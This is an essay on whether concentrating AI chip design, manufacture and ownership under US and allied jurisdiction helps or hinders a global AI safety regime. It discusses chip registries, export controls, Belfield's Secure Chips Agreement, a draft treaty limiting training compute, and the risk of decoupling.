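# Whether concentrating AI computing power in one jurisdiction makes global AI safety regimes easier or harder

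## Where AI chips are made and used, and whose law reaches them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, measured in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. For the largest systems, it comes from AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 built for big data centers. A few firms in the United States and allied countries design and manufacture nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. US companies own most of the finished chips, and US law reaches much of the supply chain in between. Many proposals for limiting dangerous AI development would work through this hardware, so it matters whether having so much of it within one country's reach makes a worldwide agreement easier or harder to build.

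Hardware attracts regulators because it is physical. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast it with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. A training cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Its owner can also shut users out of it and report its capacity as a number. They also point out that only a few firms can carry out the key steps of chip production.

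A global safety regime here means a set of rules on dangerous AI development that binds many states, including the leading ones, along with ways to check and enforce those rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide such an agreement into the rules themselves, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical machinery of verification. Many designs start from a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies to a training run or a facility. Inspectors would then need chip tracking, a record of who holds each AI chip and where it is, from the factory to its disposal. They might add location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale, by inspection or by a signal from the chip. Some designs also require an operating licence, a renewable code that a chip would need to keep running.

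An export control, unlike a global regime, is a national rule that bans certain exports or requires a government licence for them. A state can use one purely to stay ahead of a rival while accepting no limit on itself, which fairly describes most US chip policy toward China. The tools overlap, since both export controls and a global regime depend on knowing where chips go, though the record of US export controls is only indirect evidence about a global regime. It can show how well a government can hold hardware back and how other states react, but not much about how the United States would behave under limits that also applied at home.

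People disagree in roughly three ways about how concentration affects safety regimes. Some hold that it makes enforcement feasible, because a regime needs the cooperation of only a few suppliers. Others expect control by one state to provoke diversion, the movement of chips to users or countries that their export terms do not allow. They also expect it to lead in time to a parallel supply chain, a second route to making AI chips that does not depend on the controlling state or its allies. A third group thinks the effect depends on how and when the state uses its control. All three views start from the same industrial geography, in which the United States has a smaller share than the phrase "one jurisdiction" suggests.

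### From a design in California to a finished chip

Nvidia designs the processor for its GB300, a Blackwell-generation product, in California and owns no factory. Most of its serious competitors are also American. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates who holds the world's AI chips. It covers products from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and only Huawei is based outside the United States. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for most of the world's AI compute.

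The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab prints the circuit pattern with light, a process called lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines. This is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step that so few suppliers can perform that they can deny it to others. Even so, EUV machines depend on more than one country, since their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and their light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

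The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, buys these machines and uses them to make Nvidia's chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier. Samsung of South Korea had 6 percent and SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, had 5 percent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports a similar share for TSMC in the previous quarter, 72.5 percent.

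These shares understate TSMC's position in AI because they cover every kind of chip that contract makers produce, including cheap ones that manage power or drive a screen. Koopmanschap and Barten describe TSMC as making almost all advanced logic chips. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects a much lower TSMC share of 44 percent for 2026, but that is a share of a much wider industry that includes companies making chips of their own design.

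An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory layers that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier, a lead it owed to being a key supplier to Nvidia, as Jie (2026) explains in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. By October, the investment bank Bernstein thought Samsung had overtaken it, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter against $7.6 billion, according to Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred those numbers from South Korean export statistics by region, so they are uncertain. Which of the two leads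 hardly matters for jurisdiction, because both are South Korean and together they have about five sixths of the market.

In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC's version, called CoWoS, has no rival of comparable scale or yield. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. A state that controlled the printing of chips but not their packaging could not finish them itself.

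### What the Arizona plants change

The United States is in that position for now. TSMC says it chose Phoenix in 2020 for its first advanced US site and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. The first fab there began mass production in late 2024, using what the industry calls a 4-nanometer (nm) process (smaller numbers mean newer generations). By October 2025 it was increasing production of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Marquez 2025, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*). The first GB300 processors came off the Arizona line in July 2026 and were then flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*).

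The rest of TSMC's Arizona site will take years to build. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that equipment was due to enter the second fab at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027, while the fourth was still at site preparation. TSMC aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027. It broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, with no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC's current plans include six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. TrendForce, citing a report in the Taiwanese press, puts the eventual number of fabs at ten.

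If TSMC carries this out, the United States will be able to make and package advanced AI chips at home, and it will depend less on Taiwan. It will still buy most of its HBM from South Korean companies and its EUV machines from ASML, a Dutch company that needs a licence from its own government to ship them to China. "One jurisdiction" is therefore shorthand for a group of friendly states with one dominant member, and a safety regime that relied on this supply chain would need the consent of the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments as well as the US government. China is partly outside the group, with its own chip designers, fabs and memory makers, though they operate at a much smaller scale in AI.

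### Who owns the chips, and where they are

The distribution of computing power is more lopsided once the chips reach data centers. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. It converts them using each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's recent TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design.

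Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US data center companies, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had shrunk.

Nobody has counted these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates from sales. Nvidia has said that around half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. This method is reasonable for a very large buyer such as Microsoft but much weaker for small buyers.

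Koopmanschap and Barten used the same data to work out how much of the world's stock has a known owner. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.36 million to everyone else. (They write of "chips", but the totals match Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.) The last group includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that buy for their own use, and research laboratories. Epoch AI can therefore name the owners of 78 percent of the stock, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent, partly because its researchers looked only for large sites. Even with a complete list of owners, an inspector would still have to find out where most of the stock is housed.

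Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, so a regulator could reach most of the leading American developers through a few cloud providers. Chinese developers also rent chips, including some abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign servers that Chinese users reach over the internet. That is about 14 percent of the world total of 20 million, well over double the share that Chinese companies own in Epoch AI's count.

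Data on where AI chips are located is worse than data on who owns them. Epoch AI's ownership data does not record location, and American companies often build data centers abroad. The usual figure for location is Synergy Research Group's estimate that the United States had 54 percent of the world's hyperscale data center capacity in 2025. That estimate includes data centers used for other work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls, so it is only a rough guide to where AI chips are.

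### Territory and the nationality of the operator

A government can have legal authority over a chip on three grounds. The simplest is territory, which lets a state regulate activity that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. The United States can therefore regulate every data center in the country, whoever owns it, and every fab in Arizona. The Netherlands has the same right over ASML's factory, as does Malaysia over a data center in Johor.

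A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires American providers to hand over records under a valid order even if the server is in another country, and China has comparable laws. Applied to compute, the same principle would let the US government require an American company to keep records on its customers in Frankfurt or São Paulo, check what they run, or cut them off.

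How far this route extends depends on who operates the world's data centers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 data center projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a combined reported investment of $360 billion. Some are built and some are only planned. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find news reports, government announcements and industry sources, then reviewed every entry by hand. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in.

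| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company of the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The main finding is the gap between the first two columns. American companies run fewer than one in five of these projects, but those projects are large and account for nearly half of the money. Chinese companies run 8 percent of the projects on the list. Most of these, 6 percent of the list, are abroad, but they are small and account for only about 1 percent of investment. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each have more than $10 billion in projects for which the researchers found no American or Chinese operator.

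Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with Synergy's. If 54 percent of capacity is in the United States, and American companies run 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, then the United States has some jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Using the higher share for AI projects gives 80 percent.

That sum is useful for little more than an order of magnitude. It combines a measure of hyperscale capacity with a measure of announced investment, and the two need not move together. It also assumes that no American company runs any of the projects whose operator is unknown. Among projects with a known operator, the US share of investment is about 75 percent, and using that share in the same formula gives 88 or 89 percent. The list probably also misses a good deal of capacity beyond US reach in China, where public information is scarce and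 American operators are rare, which would make the sum too high. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

More basically, as Richardson and colleagues state, a legal claim does not guarantee control. The host country also has a claim, based on territory, and the country whose citizens' data is on the servers may have one too. Which claim prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's willingness to cooperate, and any agreements between the governments. For example, a US order to switch off a cluster in France would go to a company with French staff, French permits and a French electricity contract.

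### The foreign direct product rule

The last route, the foreign direct product rule, is peculiar to export law. It extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Roughly, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US control if it meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a plant that depends on equipment that is. Second, it must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Nearly every advanced chip in the world meets the first condition, because chip designers everywhere use American design software and advanced fabs use American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. The US government applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

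The rule has power over foreign firms because they risk losing access to American tools and customers. It applies when a product changes hands, and has less control over what a chip computes once it is running in a foreign data center. Richardson and colleagues therefore see operators as a complement to export controls, because an operator can police hardware that has already arrived. They also warn that the reach of export controls lasts only as long as fabs find American technology hard to replace.

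In its controls of October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, required a licence for sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both processing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It applied the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so a fab in Taiwan also needed a licence to make them for a Chinese customer. It restricted the sale of American equipment to Chinese fabs capable of making advanced logic or memory chips, and it required US citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping those fabs. The Bureau gave military uses and human rights abuses as its reasons. The controls did not limit what anyone could train in the United States. The US government has changed the rules several times since, tightening some and loosening others.

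Allies have influenced how far the rule reaches. When the Bureau extended it to foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which license such exports themselves. The same package brought South Korean high-bandwidth memory under US export controls.

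## The case that concentration makes a global regime easier

Enforcing worldwide limits on AI hardware would require knowing where the chips are and being able to withhold new ones from states that broke the rules. On the optimistic view, concentration makes both easier because a few governments could do most of the tracking and withholding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that keeping compute in few countries, for example through export controls, makes monitoring easier because "it reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial".

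They also describe a case in which nobody would need a treaty. If the United States kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong security around trained models, it could regulate the most advanced AI by domestic law, at least in the short term, without fearing that someone else was building it. The rest of their report deals with a world in which domestic law is not enough and the governments that control the supply of chips would have to use that control to build an agreement.

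### Detecting, denying and counting compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing hardware: outsiders can detect compute, its holder can deny it to others, a regulator can count it, and few firms supply it.

Large AI clusters are detectable mostly by their size and electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and a site that large needs permits and a grid connection. The biggest sites were also rare when Sastry and colleagues wrote, with an estimated 140 data centers above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite photographs do not show whether a hall holds AI chips or ordinary servers.

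The holder of a chip can deny it to others by unplugging it or ending a rental. Capacity that one user is using is also unavailable to anyone else. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Counting chips is even simpler than withholding them, because they are separate objects with known speeds and memory sizes, while the skill of a company's researchers has no comparable unit.

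Compute could be detected, withheld and counted even in a world with fifty chipmakers. A data center would draw just as much power, and its owner could still unplug it. Sastry and colleagues argue that concentration makes these tasks easier because a regulator can begin at the few places where chips originate. New suppliers also appear slowly. EUV machines alone took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

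### From a count to a reason to join

The argument for a global regime starts with recording chips where they are made. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors there could record each new chip before it leaves. Finding chips afterwards is much harder. Millions were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. From a distance, a chip looks much like any other computer part, and it gives off nothing like the radiation that helps inspectors find nuclear material.

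*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the record to the stages before and after chip manufacture. An international body would track the machines and components that a fab needs, to catch anyone setting up secret production. It would also record who holds each chip afterwards, and cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

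Once the supplying states have such a record, they can attach conditions to supply. A government that wanted new chips would first have to regulate its own AI developers to an agreed standard and let outsiders check compliance. States would then have a reason to join even if they cared little about AI safety. The agreement could also work before every state had signed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could make a halt effective without every country joining.

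Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, which makes it harder for a state to join the regime, build up a supply and leave. New generations of chips overtake old ones within years or even months, so a developer that loses access to the next generation soon cannot compete. In this respect chips suit conditional supply better than uranium does, because stockpiled enriched uranium does not become obsolete.

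The argument from ageing is sound for a state that wants to keep up with the leaders, but it is weaker if the worry is that a state will reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. Researchers keep finding ways to train models to a given capability with less compute, so a stockpile too old to compete with the leaders could still become dangerous.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, uses this reasoning to propose two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for advanced AI, check that states followed them and help spread the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by controlling the supply of chips. Belfield models the plan on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970.

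He borrows Article III of the treaty, whose text UNODA, the UN disarmament office, publishes as the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The article's first paragraph requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks to stop the member from diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. In the second paragraph, members promise not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. A country that wants fuel and technology from members for its reactors therefore has to let inspectors in.

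Belfield proposes almost the same bargain for AI chips. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the AI agency had not found compliant. He thinks this could be easier to enforce than the nuclear version. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls a list of goods that have both civilian and nuclear uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. The companies at those steps are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so the agreement would need the active participation of only those five.

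It would also leave most of the electronics industry alone. In an earlier paper, Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

The count of manufacturers is good evidence of who can supply chips, but little evidence of what happens to them afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons need a much higher level than power stations. An inspector in a data center has no such measurement, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work and look the same while doing either. Even with a perfect record of who holds which chip, inspectors would still need a way to tell what the chips were being used for.

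Belfield proposes building the agreement in four phases. In the first, chips get unique identifiers, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. He thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Oracle now ranks among the largest American owners of AI chips, so the list already looks a little short, but the order of magnitude is right.

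The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is held accountable, which gives every distributor a reason to check its customers. Auditors would need to visit only a random sample of holders, because a data center big enough for a leading training run needs a great many chips.

An auditor can detect the sale of a small share of a company's chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a cloud company claims to hold 20,000 chips but has quietly sold 300 of them, or 1.5 percent. An auditor who picks 200 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes the company cannot swap serial numbers or borrow chips for the day, so the identifiers have to be hard to forge.

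Belfield concedes that restricting supply gives people a reason to get around the restriction by smuggling chips, looking for training methods that need less compute, or building their own supply chain. He replies that the export controls already create all these incentives. He adds that most assessments found limited diversion, and that China was years if not decades from making its own advanced AI chips despite heavy investment.

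The first part of the reply works only against someone who accepts the export controls but objects to the agreement. It doesn't show that the controls are worth the evasion they provoke. The rest depends on facts that are two years old and may have changed. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (August 2025) described the controls as leaky and difficult to enforce. If diversion is large, a registry is more necessary, but conditional supply is a weaker incentive because a state can get chips without meeting the conditions.

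In the third phase, members would require security features inside the chips. Belfield thinks they could do this because all production of the latest AI chips would take place in member states. Some features, such as location verification, would track chips, and others, such as an operating licence, would limit their use. A cap on the speed of connections between chips would stop a buyer from joining them into a large cluster, and members could sell capped chips to countries they did not trust with ordinary ones. Under multiparty control, a large training run would start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Belfield puts this phase third because the engineering takes time, and any feature would reach the world's stock only as new chips replaced old ones.

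In the fourth phase, members would withhold advanced chips from any state that stayed outside the agency's safety regime. Belfield's main target is what he calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts companies with low taxes. He asks why the chip-producing states would keep supplying a place that undercut both their security and their own companies. This is somewhat persuasive, because a government that has imposed costly rules on its developers has a commercial reason to stop them from moving abroad, even if it has lost interest in safety.

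### Who would be left out

The fourth phase also divides the world into states that may buy advanced chips and states that may not. Critics have long complained about a similar divide in the nuclear treaty, and Belfield expects the same complaint here. He says the limits could be resented by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are large buyers without effective rules for advanced AI.

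He does not rebut this directly, but two features of his plan reduce the problem. His AI agency would have a duty to spread access and benefits as well as to police, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. And any state could qualify by adopting the standards, whereas the nuclear treaty reserves weapons for countries that had tested one before 1967. "Chips for Peace", a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, goes further by making sharing the benefits of safe AI one of three commitments, alongside regulating AI at home and preventing outsiders from undercutting the other two. The United States and its allies could exclude others from chips and data centers under this plan too. Sharing might make the bargain more attractive, but buyers would still depend on the sellers to keep their commitments.

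The remaining objection is that China would see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield finds this only partly fair. His agreement would improve on the 2024 controls, which he says shut China out of advanced chips altogether, because it would let China regain access by giving verifiable assurances.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, Belfield thinks the AI agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. He cites general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. To regain access, China would then need certification from an inspectorate in which it had no vote, and Beijing could reasonably doubt that it would ever get it.

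All these replies depend on political support for export controls lasting. Belfield writes that any critic must reckon with controls that already affect the whole world market and have enough support in both US parties to continue for the foreseeable future. His agreement would only make better use of controls that would exist anyway, and tightening them in the meantime would keep the agreement possible.

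Belfield's plan needs a supplier willing to lose customers, and US policy put that assumption in doubt within a year. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, the White House made exporting the "full AI technology stack" a goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, arguing that other countries would otherwise adopt rivals' products. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed up the aim as "Winning the AI race = market share". The United States did not abolish its controls, but a government that wants its companies to sell as many chips as possible has less reason to make each sale depend on a safety inspection.

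### A draft treaty that relies on the same suppliers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same few companies but proposes a different kind of agreement. It drafts a treaty, with articles and commentary, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead it together as the first two members of its governing council, each with a veto.

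The treaty sets two compute thresholds. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared to inspectors. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register, which they must update at least every 90 days. They must also give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

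Under the treaty, inspectors would track new chips through the supply chain, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory through packaging and testing to installation in a declared facility. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders.

Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, even between members. This is stricter than the rules for AI chips because a fab can keep producing for many years, while an AI chip is typically useful for only a few. Otherwise, a state could join, build an industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

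Scher and colleagues judge that inspectors could monitor existing AI chip production because so few companies supply the chip designs, processors, memory and EUV machines. Production was concentrated even within TSMC, since most AI chips at the time used versions of a 5 nm process that probably only two or three of its plants supported. They warn against overstating this concentration, because China has its own supply chain, but still consider monitoring feasible.

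The incentive to join is the same as in Belfield's plan. Members may own and make AI chips under supervision, while outsiders lose their supply. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could cut off that access too. If inspectors could not prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to halt production of new AI chips entirely. That would be expensive, but the same few governments could do it.

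Concentration also complicates the treaty, because most of the relevant chip plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan could hardly sign as an equal party to a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Something similar might work for chip plants, though inspectors there would see far more valuable commercial secrets than in a civilian reactor.

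Giving China a veto addresses the charge of antagonism better than Belfield's route back does, because China would help run the inspections. It would also require much more of the United States, which would have to give up its lead and accept inspectors in its own data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. Their treaty is evidence that a concentrated supply chain would make a joint regime practical to run, but not that the country with the most control would agree to one.

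### What 15,000 missing chips would mean

Suppose the world's fabs make 1,000,000 AI chips in a year, each as powerful as one H100 and with its own serial number. Owners list 985,000 of them in a registry. The other 15,000 have left the factory, but nobody admits to having them.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total, so even a record that is 98.5 percent complete may leave out too many. By their arithmetic, 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day. A cluster of 15,000 chips at the same efficiency would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ a day. It would pass the draft treaty's ban threshold in 19 hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers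 to report training runs at that level.

If production rose to 10 million chips and the gap stayed at 15,000, the record would be 99.85 percent complete, but the hidden cluster would be just as powerful. If the same chips were split among about 940 separate owners, each owner would be within the treaty's allowance of 16 and would need about two years to reach the banned level. Regulators would therefore want to know quickly whether the missing chips had gone to one buyer or to hundreds. The chain of custody would give investigators a place to start if, for example, 12,000 of the missing chips had last belonged to the same reseller.

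The calculation also depends on an accurate count of the chips produced. A fab could make more chips than it reported, or someone could build a secret fab to produce what Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips". They consider both unlikely for chips near the leading edge, which are very difficult to produce. Inspectors could also put instruments on the manufacturing equipment and look for undeclared purchases of materials.

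Inspectors could also check the number of chips against memory deliveries. If each chip in the example carries six memory stacks, a million chips need six million stacks. If the memory makers' records showed deliveries of 6.3 million, inspectors could ask about the extra 300,000, which would be enough for 50,000 more chips if the packaging plants had spoiled none of them. With three big memory makers, these records would be manageable to check.

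More chipmakers would make all of this less reliable. In the second row of the table, ten firms inside the regime make 100,000 chips each. Eight of them lose track of 1.5 percent of their chips, as before, but two keep poor records and lose track of 5 percent. In the third row, one well-monitored producer makes a million chips, and a second producer, which is outside the regime, makes another 100,000 and reports nothing.

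| Producers | Chips made | Chips registered | Gap that the registry shows | Chips actually unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, monitored | 1,000,000 | 985,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Ten, monitored, two with poor records | 1,000,000 | 978,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| One monitored, one outside | 1,100,000 | 985,000 | 15,000 | 115,000 |

Poor record-keeping widens the gap by about half, but regulators can see the problem and send more inspectors. The outside producer is far more serious because it increases the number of unregistered chips more than sevenfold without any visible change in the registry.

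China's place in an agreement matters most here. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would include Chinese fabs in monitoring from the start, but an agreement among US allies, which Belfield thought more likely, would leave them producing chips outside it. Both plans restrict chipmaking equipment partly to keep any outside producer small. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines and other critical components could probably prevent covert production for years, unless another way of making advanced chips becomes viable.

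## The case that control by one state makes a global regime harder

Critics of concentration expect the controlling state to cause chip producers outside the regime to multiply. A government that can cut others off from AI chips gives them a motive to get chips elsewhere, and every cut-off or threat of one strengthens that motive. By the time the United States wanted to build a safety regime, it might already have used up its advantage against China.

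Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) claims that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It also argues that erratic US policy gives allies a reason to spread their digital infrastructure among several friendly states, and that a system with no single controller would be harder to get around. It offers little support for this last claim. A regime covering ten chipmakers, for example, would involve ten sets of records, and someone would still have to make all ten companies follow the same rules.

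Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through hardware, warn that restricting chips could lead to decoupling, the creation of a wholly separate supply chain. At first, buyers who cannot get the best chips smuggle them, use chips below the control limits, or rent computing power from cloud companies. Over time, they have a growing incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement, though Sastry and colleagues think China would find this extremely hard. Decoupling would make the two sides less dependent on each other and governments less able to govern AI through compute.

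Decoupling would do more harm to a global regime than to an export control. An export control still achieves something if the rival ends up with worse chips several years late. A global regime has to count chips wherever they are made, and a state with good fabs of its own would lose little if the members stopped supplying it. That state may also turn inspectors away, because it built the fabs to escape pressure from the governments that now want to inspect them.

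### Weaponized interdependence

People on both sides of this argument use the theory in Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to become lopsided, whereas many scholars of international relations had expected globalization to spread power out by making every country depend on many others. Newcomers connect to whoever is already well connected, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and the busiest firms learn fastest. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and rivals struggle to displace them because they must persuade many users to move at once.

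Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own purposes. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

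However, a state with legal authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and cut banks off from it. On the internet, US agencies collected enormous amounts of information but had no comparable means of making American technology companies shut other countries out. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it used that authority only when all its members agreed.

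The United States meets both conditions for AI chips because it has authority over the main designers and an export control office with a foreign direct product rule. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a chip registry would depend on the panopticon effect and conditional supply on the chokepoint effect. The comparison with finance is loose because a bank that loses SWIFT loses the service that day, while a country that loses its chip supplier keeps the chips it already has. The harm builds up over years, during which the country can look for another supplier.

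Farrell and Newman themselves warn that using a hub can weaken it. They expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the drawbacks, and they expect more states to look for a way out as the privileged state exploits its position more. They cite China, whose government reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American suppliers in 2018. They also cite Russia, where Western threats over SWIFT in 2014 prompted plans for alternative payment systems.

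Allies could damage a global regime more than rivals could by leaving it. Farrell and Newman point out that the West European allies are the states most likely to control other key hubs or be able to set up credible alternatives. For chips, the equivalent states would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A regime could survive for some time if China built a second-rate supply chain, but it could hardly survive if ASML and TSMC arranged their business to avoid American law.

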